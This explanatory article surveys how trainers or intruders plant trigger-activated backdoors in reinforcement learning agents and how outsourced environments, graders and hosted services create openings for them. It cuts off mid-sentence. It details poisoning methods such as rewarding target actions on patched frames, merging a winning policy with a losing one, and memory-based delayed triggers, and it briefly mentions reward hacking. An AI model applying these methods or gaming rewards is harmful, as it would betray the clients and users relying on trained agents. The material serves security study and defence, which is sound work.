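# Malicious or compromised trainers of reinforcement learning agents

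## What a malicious or compromised trainer can do

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Engineers use it for robots, game players, trading systems and language models. Training takes computing power, usually a simulated environment, and people who can run both, so organisations that lack these often hand some or all of the work to an outsider. That outsider can teach the program a harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the signal its trigger.

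Suppose a firm orders driving software for a small delivery robot. The supplier trains the software in simulation, and before paying, the firm tests the robot on a few hundred crossings. The robot waits for other traffic, crosses and reaches its destination, so the firm accepts it. Weeks later someone hangs a plus-shaped piece of foam beside a crossing, and the robot, which had begun to slow down, accelerates into the vehicle in front of it. The firm's test was fair by ordinary standards, but it didn't include that foam shape. The purchase is invented, but *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this behaviour in a wheeled robot in a laboratory.

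### Client, trainer and attacker

The firm in this story is the client, which orders, receives and deploys the agent. The trainer runs all or part of the training for the client. The attacker wants the crash and may be the trainer or someone else. A malicious trainer embeds the harmful behaviour deliberately. A compromised trainer is honest, but an attacker has taken over its staff, its systems or one of its suppliers.

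The threat first appeared in work on image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who sends a trainer the design of a neural network and gets back the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the network computes). The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she holds back some labelled images and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. The attacker has to pass that test without having seen the images, and still control the network's answer whenever the trigger is present. In the paper's experiments, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign made a traffic-sign network misread the sign, while the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. The backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

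Clients are in much the same position today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) observes that users can easily check some simple properties of a model they receive, but struggle to confirm anything about its worst-case behavior.

How much an attacker can do depends on its access, and a malicious trainer has the most. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, it can add training examples, change the learning algorithm's settings, or set the network's parameters by hand. The trainer also writes the records that a client might later ask to see.

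An intruder usually has less access than a malicious trainer. In *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker has broken into the machine on which the agent trains, reads the agent's observations, actions and rewards there, and alters a limited share of the observations and rewards. The attacker in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) needs even less access, and either slips code into a software component that the trainer downloads or tampers with the finished file on its way to the client. The paper calls the earliest compromised stage the "point of infection". With a corrupted library, that is when the trainer brought the library in, even though the damage emerges during the training run. The laboratory robot belongs with these cases because the attacker had written the simulator.

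A client looking only at the delivered file may be unable to tell a malicious trainer from a compromised one. The difference shows once someone becomes suspicious, because a compromised but honest trainer has every reason to investigate its machines, while a malicious one would rather hand over logs that show nothing wrong.

### States, actions and rewards

To see how anyone plants such a behaviour, one needs to know what the training consists of. An agent and its environment take turns. The environment is in some state; the agent chooses an action; the environment gives back a reward and moves to a new state; and so on until the task ends. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, a bundle of five things written $M = (S, A, R, T, \gamma)$:

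- $S$ is the set of states: every arrangement of robot, crossing and traffic that can occur.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the speeds at which the robot can turn its wheels.
- $R$ is the reward function, which attaches a number to what happens, say +10 for reaching the far side and −50 for a collision.
- $T$ is the transition function. Given the present state and the action, it gives the probability of each possible next state, and so stands for the physics of the robot and the habits of other drivers.
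- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Under the Markov assumption, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real agents often cannot observe the full state. For example, a single image from a robot's camera does not show how fast another vehicle is moving. Such agents need some memory of what they have observed.

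The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the function that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. One recorded run of the policy in its environment is a rollout, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and the rewards above, a robot that waits for traffic and arrives at step 20 earns a return of $10 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 3.6. If it dashes across and arrives at step 10, it earns about 6.0. If it dashes and collides at step 5, it earns about −38.7. Dashing is therefore better only if it leads to a collision less than about 5% of the time. The rewards already imply that the robot should wait for traffic, so the programmer doesn't need to write that rule.

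The network learns this by repetition. It starts with largely arbitrary behaviour and produces a batch of rollouts. For each recorded action, the learning algorithm compares the return that followed with the policy's usual return from that state. It makes actions that did better than usual more probable and those that did worse less probable, and the updated policy then produces the next batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, also limits how far one update can move the policy. The laboratory robot's training run lasted two million steps, which is a modest number.

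The algorithm takes the recorded states, actions and rewards as given. Suppose someone edits the records so that, in the few rollouts where a foam cross was in view, dashing across the road shows a reward of +50 whatever happened. A standard algorithm run on these records will teach the agent to dash when the cross is in view and wait when it is not.

### The two aims of a backdoor

Let $\delta(s)$ be the state $s$ with the trigger added, and let $a^{+}$ be the attacker's target action. Let $\pi$ be the policy that honest training would have produced, and let $\pi^{+}$ be the backdoored policy. The attacker's first aim is control, which means that $\pi^{+}$ should take $a^{+}$ almost every time in triggered states.

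$$\pi^{+}(a^{+} \mid \delta(s)) \approx 1 \quad \text{for states } s \text{ in } S$$

The second aim is stealth. Let $V^{M}_{\pi}(s)$, the value of a state, be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect on average when it starts from $s$ in the client's own task $M$. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy should do about as well as the clean one:

$$V^{M}_{\pi^{+}}(s) \approx V^{M}_{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for states } s \text{ in } S$$

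In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues state the same two aims as optimisation problems, in which the attacker alters the training task to maximise the average probability of the target action and minimise the average gap in value. The aims need not conflict, although the paper calls them competing and crude attacks do sacrifice one for the other. In the paper's theory the triggered states lie wholly outside $S$ (in practice they need only be rare there), so a network can behave one way inside $S$ and another way outside it. The client's acceptance test draws its cases from $S$, so more testing of the same sort measures the average return more precisely but does not help the tester find the trigger.

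The stealth condition also constrains only returns, not individual actions. A backdoored robot might take corners slightly wider than a clean one and still satisfy the formula, so someone who looks at more than the score might still be able to tell the two policies apart when the gap in return is small.

Three measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants. *SleeperNets* computes it by recording an ordinary rollout, adding the trigger to every observation, and measuring the probability of the target action. Where actions are continuous, like wheel speeds, the agent cannot be expected to match the target exactly, so the 2026 robot study counts a success when every control is within 0.2 of its target on a scale from −1 to 1. Benign return is the backdoored agent's return when no trigger is present, often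 given as a percentage of a clean agent's return. The poisoning rate, usually written $\beta$, is the share of training steps or examples that the attacker alters. It was 1% in the robot experiments, so the trigger appeared in roughly 20,000 of the two million training steps.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the benign return, which is the return the agent earns when the trigger is absent. In the *SleeperNets* comparison, one older method left the benign return on a highway-merging task fully intact, but the agent took the target action in only 0.2% of triggered cases, so the client had in effect received a clean policy. Another succeeded in 73% of triggered cases on a car-racing task but cut the benign return to about 27% of normal, so a client would be unlikely to accept the agent. The attack that the paper proposes succeeded in 100% of triggered cases on the highway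 task and kept the benign return at 99% of normal.

These figures are limited measures of danger. Adding the trigger to a recorded observation shows how the network responds, but not whether an attacker could put the trigger in front of a real camera at the right moment. The target action may also be harmless in many of the states where the agent takes it. Calculating benign return as a percentage requires a cleanly trained agent for comparison, which researchers can train but a client who needs the trainer cannot.

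The poisoning rate matters mostly to attackers who need to avoid detection. An intruder must keep it low because an honest trainer may inspect its own data. But a malicious trainer working on its own machines can alter as much data as it likes, as long as the policy it delivers still performs well.

### Failures that are not backdoors

Trained agents go wrong for many reasons, most of them innocent. A robot that never met rain in its simulator may crash in the rain, and honest training in the same simulator would probably have produced the same weakness. In principle, an investigator can distinguish a backdoor from an innocent weakness by showing the suspected trigger to a clean policy and checking whether it fails too. *TrojDRL*, one of the first studies of backdoors in reinforcement learning, includes in its definition of the attack the condition that a clean policy should not fail on the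 trigger. Backdoors can also be set off by patterns the attacker never planned, as Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*. This is a problem for the attacker, because a user who stumbles on such a pattern may discover the backdoor.

An attacker can also wait until an honestly trained agent is deployed and then search for inputs that confuse it, known as adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues describe these as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker looking for such bugs has to use whatever inputs happen to work, whereas one who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance and can make it look ordinary. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of their input and treat them specially. That seems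 right, and it means that making honestly trained models more robust will not by itself protect a client from a dishonest trainer.

An attacker may also sabotage training so thoroughly that the resulting model is bad at its job. In an earlier experiment that Gu and colleagues discuss, poisoning a tenth of the data led a jointly trained classifier to get one class wrong 99% of the time. Any held-out test set would have revealed the failure, and the model would probably never have gone into use.

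### Why a sequence of decisions changes the problem

A reinforcement learning agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next image. For example, a robot that accelerates for half a second can end up in the middle of a crossing, and even a sensible policy from that point on may be unable to save it. An attacker therefore needs only brief control, at a moment when a mistake is hard to recover from.

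It is also harder to tell when an agent has made a mistake than when a classifier has, because testers have the correct label for every image but not the correct wheel speed for every instant of a drive. The client mostly judges the agent by its return, which combines the results of hundreds of decisions into one number.

An agent with memory can keep acting on a trigger after the trigger has disappeared, as Yang and colleagues showed in a 2019 experiment. Their agent crosses a grid with randomly placed holes. It sees only the adjacent squares and uses a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) to keep track of where it has been. It normally walks to the user's goal in one corner. In the demonstration, the trigger appears in its field of view only at step 12, and the agent turns and walks to the attacker's goal in the opposite corner because the network has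 stored the fact that it saw the trigger. Yang and colleagues add that an attacker could train a second signal to switch the agent back to normal, or have the agent behave normally until a critical decision. A backdoor with this kind of delay would be very hard to investigate, because the sensor record from the minute of the accident might not contain the trigger.

*TrojDRL* brought backdoors to agents playing Atari video games in the same year. Both attacks add the trigger directly to what the agent observes, which is easy in a game but harder in traffic. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could trigger a backdoor using only its own actions as another player in the game. Their scenario was a user who outsources training to a malicious developer. They used simulated contests such as sumo wrestling, and the trigger was the opponent briefly standing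 still. The victim had to remember this signal long enough to lose, but a recurrent network's memory fades, so they trained the hidden behaviour to fail as quickly as possible. Most triggered games ended within about 60 to 70 steps. The victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37%, depending on the game. This is much weaker than the near-certain control attackers get when they can edit the observation itself, but it is still a valuable advantage for an opponent who only has to stand still for a moment.

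## How outside parties enter the training of an agent

A company that hires a trainer usually depends on other outside parties too, because the trainer starts from another firm's model, rents computers and buys practice material. A company that trains its own agents does much the same. Each supplier gains some influence over what the agent learns, and how much depends on which part of the training it supplies.

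### One training run, part by part

Suppose a company wants an agent that files its employees' expense reports. Such requests are now common. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, report fast-growing demand for training on office tasks like this.

Training starts from a language model that can already read and write, since teaching those skills from nothing would cost far more than the agent is worth. The model then trains in an environment, here an imitation of the accounting software in which the agent can click, type and submit forms without moving real money. Each task gives the agent an instruction, such as filing a hotel bill under travel. A grader then turns the outcome into a reward. The grader may be a short program that compares the submitted form with a correct one, or a second language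 model that applies a marking scheme. If the agent has to ask an employee for a missing receipt, the environment also needs a simulated employee with its own policy. Similarly, a driving agent would need other drivers and a game-playing agent opponents.

Rollout machines then run many copies of the agent through the tasks and record what happens. The update step uses those records to adjust the policy's parameters, or weights. The system saves checkpoints periodically so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. At the end, the client receives either a file of weights or an internet address through which it can use the agent on someone else's computer.

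A different outsider can supply each part. The table sets out what each supplier can do if it keeps to its own job.

| Part | Who may supply it | What the supplier can read | What it can change | What the client normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A model developer or public download site | Nothing from the run | Any behaviour already in the model | Weights, a description, test scores |
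| Simulator or environment | A vendor, a software company, a public collection | The agent's actions | Observations, and what follows each action | Code or a packaged program, sample rollouts |
| Tasks | Contractors, vendors, public code archives | Usually nothing from the run | The situations in which the agent practises | A list, often too long to read |
| Reward code or grader | A vendor, or the host of a grading model | The agent's answers or whole rollouts | The reward | Scores, and the code or marking scheme |
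| Opponents and partners | Another developer or a public collection | Their own view of the shared environment | Their own actions | Weights, and how they play |
| Rollout machines | A cloud company, a training service, volunteers | The current policy and all the records | The records that reach the update step | The records as they arrive |
| Update step | A training service | The policy and all the records | The policy itself | Progress curves, sample outputs |
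| Checkpoint storage | A cloud company or training service | Every saved policy | The policy from which training resumes | File names, dates and sizes |
| Delivered weights | The trainer, a download site, a hosting company | The finished policy, and its inputs if the supplier also runs it | The policy, up to delivery or beyond | A file, or only the agent's answers |

These limits hold only if the client enforces them. An environment is software, and if it runs on the same machine as the update step without isolation, its author may also be able to reach the weights and checkpoints. The author would then be in the same position as the intruder in *SleeperNets*, without having to break in.

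Suppliers also sell several parts together. A hosted training service usually provides everything from the rollout machines to delivery of the trained agent. Environment vendors often build and sell the tasks and graders along with the environment, so one firm controls both what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. An attacker needs control over both to train the agent to take a target action when it sees a trigger.

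### Hosted training services

In a hosted service, the client describes the training and the provider's computers carry it out. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the client writes a program that runs on an ordinary computer and contains the training data or environment and the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The program sends the service commands to calculate how the weights should change, apply the change, generate outputs from the current model, and save and load its state. Thinking Machines promises to perform the exact computation the client specified, on openly published models, some with a trillion parameters or more, and lets the client download the result.

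A client of this service keeps its own environment and grader, so nobody can corrupt those unless the client bought them elsewhere. It relies on the provider's promise for the rest. If a dishonest provider added examples in which a trigger earned a reward, the client's program would run as before, and its progress curves could look normal. To check, the client would have to repeat some of the work on other machines, and it hired the service to avoid that expense.

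The provider does more of the work in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The client writes a grader and uploads up to 50,000 prompts. OpenAI's platform generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The client can test checkpoints during training. It uses the finished model through OpenAI's interface, so it can examine the model's answers but not its weights.

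Even the grader may be partly outside the client's control. In OpenAI's worked example, an agent answers questions about a company's security. Half of its reward comes from a simple text comparison, and the other half comes from another OpenAI model, which reads the client's marking instructions and returns a score between 0 and 1. The client can read its instructions and the scores, but it has to trust the model to apply the instructions correctly. Microsoft (2026) added three more ready-made grading models to its version of the service in April.

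OpenAI is closing its training platform. It no longer accepts new users, and according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that much of the demand had already gone to young companies such as RunRL, Osmosis and Applied Compute. They considered OpenAI's service unstable and too expensive for most customers. These companies often start from Qwen, a family of openly published Chinese models, and the finished agents run on hardware rented from another firm. A client that signs one contract may therefore depend on three companies, including two it has never dealt with.

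Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe the same division of control in *Bait*. The client chooses the tasks and assigns the rewards, while the provider runs the rollouts and the updates, and neither can tamper with the other's part. They worry about customers who misuse such services, so they treat the provider as the party that needs defending. But the division also exposes the client, because the provider controls the parts of training with direct access to the policy.

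### Purchased environments and graders

Laboratories that run their own updates still buy much of the material they train on. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments by January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

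Each vendor also depends on outsiders. Some hire programmers overseas to copy websites. Doctors, lawyers and financial professionals, often on contracts of a few months, write the tasks, the expected solutions and the marking schemes. Supervising them is hard. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was a struggle even to ensure that contractors weren't handing the work to a language model. A buyer that trusts its vendor is also trusting a large and changing group of people it hasn't met.

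Buyers test what they purchase. The fault they worry about most is reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that making a grader resist this takes many rounds of testing. These tests would probably miss a planted trigger, just as a client's acceptance test would. And because many environments on the market are bad (one researcher complained of hastily generated, buggy copies of websites), a buyer who did find a strange reward could reasonably attribute it to carelessness.

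The quantity of material also makes close inspection difficult. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. A reviewer who spent fifteen minutes on each would need about 6,200 hours, or roughly three working years, so developers leave most of the checking to programs. Kourabi and Patel describe one such process, SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the known correction, all the failing tests pass after it, and no other test breaks, which leaves 21,336 tasks. This filter confirms that each task has a solution that its tests can detect, but it doesn't show whether the surrounding code contains a deliberately planted signal.

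Outsiders can still influence environments that a laboratory builds in-house. The laboratory makes the GitHub tasks, for example, from code that strangers wrote. Barber and Denain say laboratories build their own environments to save the vendor's margin, keep training plans confidential and use their own expertise. They don't list fear of sabotage as a reason, although building in-house reduces that risk too.

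Purchasing habits affect how well a laboratory can trace a problem. OpenAI has a central team that manages its data suppliers, but at some other firms individual teams or researchers make their own contracts, according to The Information. A laboratory that buys this way may have no complete list of the people whose software shaped a given model. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and requires most of them to use particular sandboxes, which isolate running software from other systems. They attribute this rule to the difficulty of managing so many vendors, but a shared sandbox can also limit what a purchased program can reach.

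Buying a corrupted environment can have effects long after the first training run, because laboratories reuse environments for later models and feed the recorded rollouts into other stages of training. A laboratory that discovered the corruption would have to find those rollouts as well as delete the environment.

Some environments are free. Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly, runs a public collection called the Environments Hub, and has offered bounties for additions to it. Clients can read open code before running it, which may not be possible with a packaged commercial product. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, two Prime Intellect staff members describe an environment as the task, the software that connects the model to it, and the scoring method. They say the same environment can be used for evaluation as well as training. A client that uses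 one supplier's environments for both lets that supplier decide what the model is trained on and how it is tested.

### The trade with Chinese laboratories

American companies sell environments to Chinese laboratories despite tense relations between the two countries. In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that American companies were selling these laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, and that it had found at least nine companies doing so. Readers could easily infer more from both figures than the evidence supports.

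The half-billion matches Forbes's estimate of what the six largest Chinese laboratories spend each year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition, also reports the estimate in *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Data labelling covers much more than environments, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for them. It traces the estimate to two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It adds that ChinaTalk's evidence differed from company to company and doesn't establish that all nine sold environments.

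ChinaTalk attributes half of the vendor AfterQuery's $100 million in annual revenue to Chinese customers. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) gives a figure of at least $50 million, but takes it from the Forbes investigation, so the two figures may not be independent. At Mercor, one of the largest vendors, Chinese customers brought in about 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue was then reaching a rate of $2 billion a year, so their share for the quarter would be about $10 million. ChinaTalk also examined data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

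ChinaTalk is concerned that these sales help Chinese laboratories catch up. The sales also create a risk for the buyers, who are training models on programs and graders written in a rival country. Surge AI, which Forbes names as a supplier to Tencent, has also worked for the US Air Force and Army. The reports don't allege tampering, but a cautious buyer would want to know what a government could ask of such a vendor.

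Vendors have a strong incentive to sell the same environment repeatedly, because a second sale costs them almost nothing and an environment loses its value as models improve. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because those are known to work. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive access to an environment costs four to five times as much. Resale means that one corrupted environment could reach the models of several laboratories, but each additional buyer might also notice the fault. A buyer that pays for exclusivity to protect its secrets loses the chance that another buyer will find the problem.

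### When the client runs the update step

In full outsourcing, the client hands over the whole training run and gets back an agent. In shared training, the client does some of the work itself, often including the update step, and gets the rest from outside parties. Some projects also distribute rollouts across volunteers' computers, which exposes them to dishonest participants who are not bound by a contract.

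Researchers disagree about how much an attacker needs to control. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) compares published attacks on reinforcement learning by what the attacker must read or change. *TrojDRL* has to alter the agent's observations and rewards, while *BACKDOORL* assumes full control of the victim's training. Liu and colleagues call such assumptions unrealistic, and argue that anyone with that much control would have no need for an attack. This objection is fair for some scenarios involving intruders, but much weaker for a malicious trainer, who has full control because the client is paying for it. The trainer normally loses that control on delivery, and a backdoor would let them keep some of it.

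In Liu and colleagues' own attack, the only outside component is a ready-made opponent for the client's agent to practise against. The client trains the game-playing or driving agent on its own machines, with its own rewards and algorithm. Occasionally, the opponent performs a particular sequence of moves, and if the agent responds with the target action, the opponent starts playing to lose. This raises the agent's reward, so the client's algorithm correctly reinforces that response to those moves.

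Every move in this attack is legal and every reward is genuine, so an audit of the client's code would find nothing wrong. A client that runs the update step itself makes sure that the agreed algorithm ran on the recorded data and that nobody else wrote directly to the weights. It still has to ask where the data and the starting model came from, since the model may already contain a backdoor. Further training may not remove the backdoor, as Gu and colleagues' retrained traffic-sign network showed.

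### The breach at Mercor

Vendors are also targets for intruders. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that on 30 March 2026 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, which was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The data allegedly included job candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts, source code and trade secrets, and the asking price for a copy was reportedly $1 million. Within days Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly out of concern that the breach had exposed how laboratories develop their models.

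It was unclear how much training material the thieves had taken, if any. The account describes theft and contains no claim that anyone altered a task or a grader. An intruder who can copy files may not be able to change them. Stolen source code could still help someone prepare a later attack, since it may show how a grader assigns rewards and which unusual inputs go unchecked. If an intruder did change files, customers would receive the altered versions from a vendor they trusted, and the vendor might not know.

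Meta's reaction fits a fear that secrets had leaked. A customer worried about altered material would also have to compare the environments it had already received with copies made before the intrusion. It could do this only if it had kept such copies and knew roughly when the intrusion began.

### Why a trainer might cheat

A trainer might want the agent to fail at a chosen moment. A competitor would profit if a rival's trading agent sold at the wrong time, and a hostile government might want a vehicle or a software agent to fail in a crisis. For a trainer who already controls the run, planting the behaviour adds little to the cost of training. Using it is harder, because somebody must show the deployed agent the input that triggers it at the right moment. An environment vendor also can't be sure what else the agent will learn, since its product may be one of thousands used in training.

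A provider can often spy on a client without a backdoor. In OpenAI's worked example, the grading instructions include a fictional company's entire internal security policy so that the grading model can judge answers against it. A real client that did the same would give its provider the document. A backdoor could let the spying continue after the contract ends, for instance if a trigger made an office agent copy files to an outside address. This would be most useful against a client that takes the weights and runs the agent on its own machines, where the provider can no longer observe it.

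Commercial gain is a less dramatic and perhaps more tempting motive. Software companies are natural suppliers of environments that imitate their own products. OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic with the biology software firm Benchling. Barber and Denain think it likely that companies in such partnerships often help to create the environments or tasks. Such a supplier could reward the agent slightly more for choosing its own service. The arrangement makes this possible, but that is not evidence that any of these firms has done it. If the preference appeared only for certain customers or requests, it would be a backdoor with a very mild target action. A client could keep using the agent for years, because it would still complete its tasks.

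The simplest way to cheat is to do less work than the client paid for. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in this kind of training, so a trainer that produced half the promised rollouts could save over a third of the total time. It might also train a smaller model than agreed. Cheating is tempting because young training companies, according to Kourabi and Patel, often lose money while charging about a fifth of what OpenAI's platform would cost. A trainer that cuts corners plants no trigger and means the client no harm, but like a saboteur, it benefits because the client can't see what happened on its machines.

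### What holds suppliers back

Most suppliers have much more to gain from honest work than from sabotage, and their customers can leave quickly. Scale AI was one of the largest data contractors for AI laboratories, with more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. After Meta made a deal that absorbed most of the company, several other laboratories largely stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to learn what data they were buying. They left over a conflict of interest alone, so a vendor caught planting a backdoor could expect worse. A vendor with only two or three customers might not survive losing one contract.

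This deterrent has limits. Customers could read about Meta's deal in the news, but they may never learn of a backdoor. If a supplier thinks it is very unlikely to be caught, a large payment may outweigh even the risk of losing its entire business. Reputation also matters less to a firm that doesn't expect to last, and The Information describes data suppliers as having no durable advantage over one another and perhaps not much time left at the top. A company's reputation doesn't deter a bribed contractor or an intruder. It only gives the company a reason to look for them, which contracts and limits on access can strengthen.

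## Backdoors planted by a trainer who controls the run

A trainer who runs the whole process for a client can read every observation, rewrite every reward and replace the network at any time. The client sees none of this, so the trainer only has to deliver a policy that passes the acceptance test. The trainer can teach the harmful behaviour to a separate policy and merge it with a harmless one, or change the recorded rewards so that the agent learns the behaviour through ordinary training. The trainer can also edit the network after training, or plant code in the training software that corrupts every later run. An intruder who has broken into an honest trainer's systems can use some of these methods too.

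### Merging a winning policy with a losing one

In *BACKDOORL*, a game-playing agent loses after its opponent briefly stands still. Wang and colleagues built the agent from two policies. They trained one to win in the usual way. They trained the other with the reward reversed, so that it earned more by losing, and with a small penalty for every step the game lasted. The policy trained to lose did so in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing, which in one race blocked its opponent's path.

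They then wrote a short program that plays the winning policy until the trigger appears and the losing policy afterwards. A client who opened this program would find the switch, so they trained a single recurrent network to copy the program's actions and gave the client the network's parameters, in which no switch is visible. They trained the network by behavioural cloning on recorded games between the program and an opponent that sometimes showed the trigger, treating each recorded action as the correct answer for what the agent observed at that moment. The recordings leave out the variable that marks whether the trigger has appeared, so the network has to infer this from its opponent's movements.

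Wang and colleagues tested the result in four simulated contests, with 1,000 games for each measurement. Two are races, one between four-legged "ants" and one between humanoids, in which the first agent to reach its own finish line wins. In the third, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and the fourth is sumo.

| Contest | Clean agent wins | Backdoored agent wins, no trigger | Backdoored agent wins, trigger shown | Ties, trigger shown |
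|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Race (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| Runner and blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The trigger lowered the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The fall was largest in the humanoid race, where most triggered games ended in a tie. The agent lost only 21% of triggered games there, compared with 52% of ordinary games, so the trigger would help an attacker who wanted to keep the agent from winning but not one who wanted the opponent to win. In sumo, the backdoored agent's win rate in ordinary games was 7 percentage points lower than a clean agent's.

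A longer trigger works better but is easier to notice. In the ant race, the agent won 41% of games when its opponent stood still for 5 steps and 5% when the opponent stood still for 100. The attack also needs a lot of altered data. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the agent still won 44% of triggered ant races, and its win rate fell to 26% only when 40% of the data was poisoned. Altering that much data would be an obstacle for an intruder, but not for a trainer who produces the recordings.

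Wang and colleagues tested whether a client could remove the backdoor by training the agent further on 1,000 normal games, with 200 passes through the data. This weakened the backdoor in three of the four contests but did not remove it. The agent's win rate in triggered games rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the ant race, from 17.0% to 23.8% for the runner and blocker, and from 10.9% to 22.5% in sumo. In the humanoid race it fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Another 500 passes changed the results by no more than about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suspect that normal games almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does not make the network unlearn its response.

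An agent that starts losing games attracts attention. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) merge two policies in a way meant to leave the agent's score intact. They work on safe reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a cost for dangerous actions as well as a reward. The agent must maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit. For example, a car might reach its destination by driving around a hazard or straight through it, but driving through it breaks the safety limit.

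The attacker first trains a safe policy and a reckless one that ignores the cost. At each step of the final training, both policies propose an action. In ordinary states the new policy learns to copy the safe action and avoid the reckless one. When the trigger is present, the two actions swap roles. The training minimises

$$L = \lambda\, J(\pi(s), a_{\text{copy}}) - (1-\lambda)\, J(\pi(s), a_{\text{avoid}})$$

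where $J$ measures how far the policy's choice is from the given action, and $\lambda$ sets how much copying counts compared with avoiding. The backdoor meets Guo and colleagues' definition of success if the trigger raises the total cost above both its usual level and the limit. This is a yes-or-no test, so a car that barely exceeds the limit counts the same as one that drives through every hazard. The danger to a client is still clear. A firm that monitored only completed deliveries would notice nothing even while the trigger was active.

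### Paying the agent to obey the trigger

Merging policies takes at least two training runs and then a third stage to combine them. A trainer can avoid this by changing the training data without altering the learning algorithm. *TrojDRL* (2019), by Kiourti, Wardega, Jha and Li, introduced this method and demonstrated it on six Atari games. In the version for an outsourced trainer, the attacker adds a small patch to the upper left corner of the screen at regular intervals. The attacker makes the agent take the target action in half of these frames and records a reward of +1, then makes it take a different action in the other half and records −1.

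The attacker needs the penalties as well as the rewards. If every frame with the patch gave a reward of +1, the learning algorithm would associate the patch with reward regardless of the agent's action, and the agent would not learn to prefer the target action.

The paper also tests a weaker attacker who can tamper only with the environment. This attacker cannot choose the agent's actions, so it waits to see what the agent does when the patch appears and sets the reward to match. The weaker attack worked almost as well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent with the patch present lost a life after an average of 24 frames under the stronger attack and 26 under the weaker one. A clean agent facing the same patch lasted 723 frames. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 660 and 621 frames, respectively, and the clean one lasted 613. A targeted attack could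 succeed by altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for why control over actions adds so little. Forcing an agent to take an action makes it try that action more often but doesn't change what happens afterwards, so the action looks no more worthwhile to the agent.

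What happens afterwards can also defeat a fixed reward. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 for every step it stays on the road, with a discount factor of 0.9. A car that never leaves the road has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so after any safe step the rest of the drive is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The attacker wants the car to swerve off the road when it passes a certain sticker. Swerving ends the drive, so nothing follows it. If the attacker pays +1 for swerving and −1 for anything else, and triggers are rare enough to ignore later ones, the agent's choices at the sticker are worth

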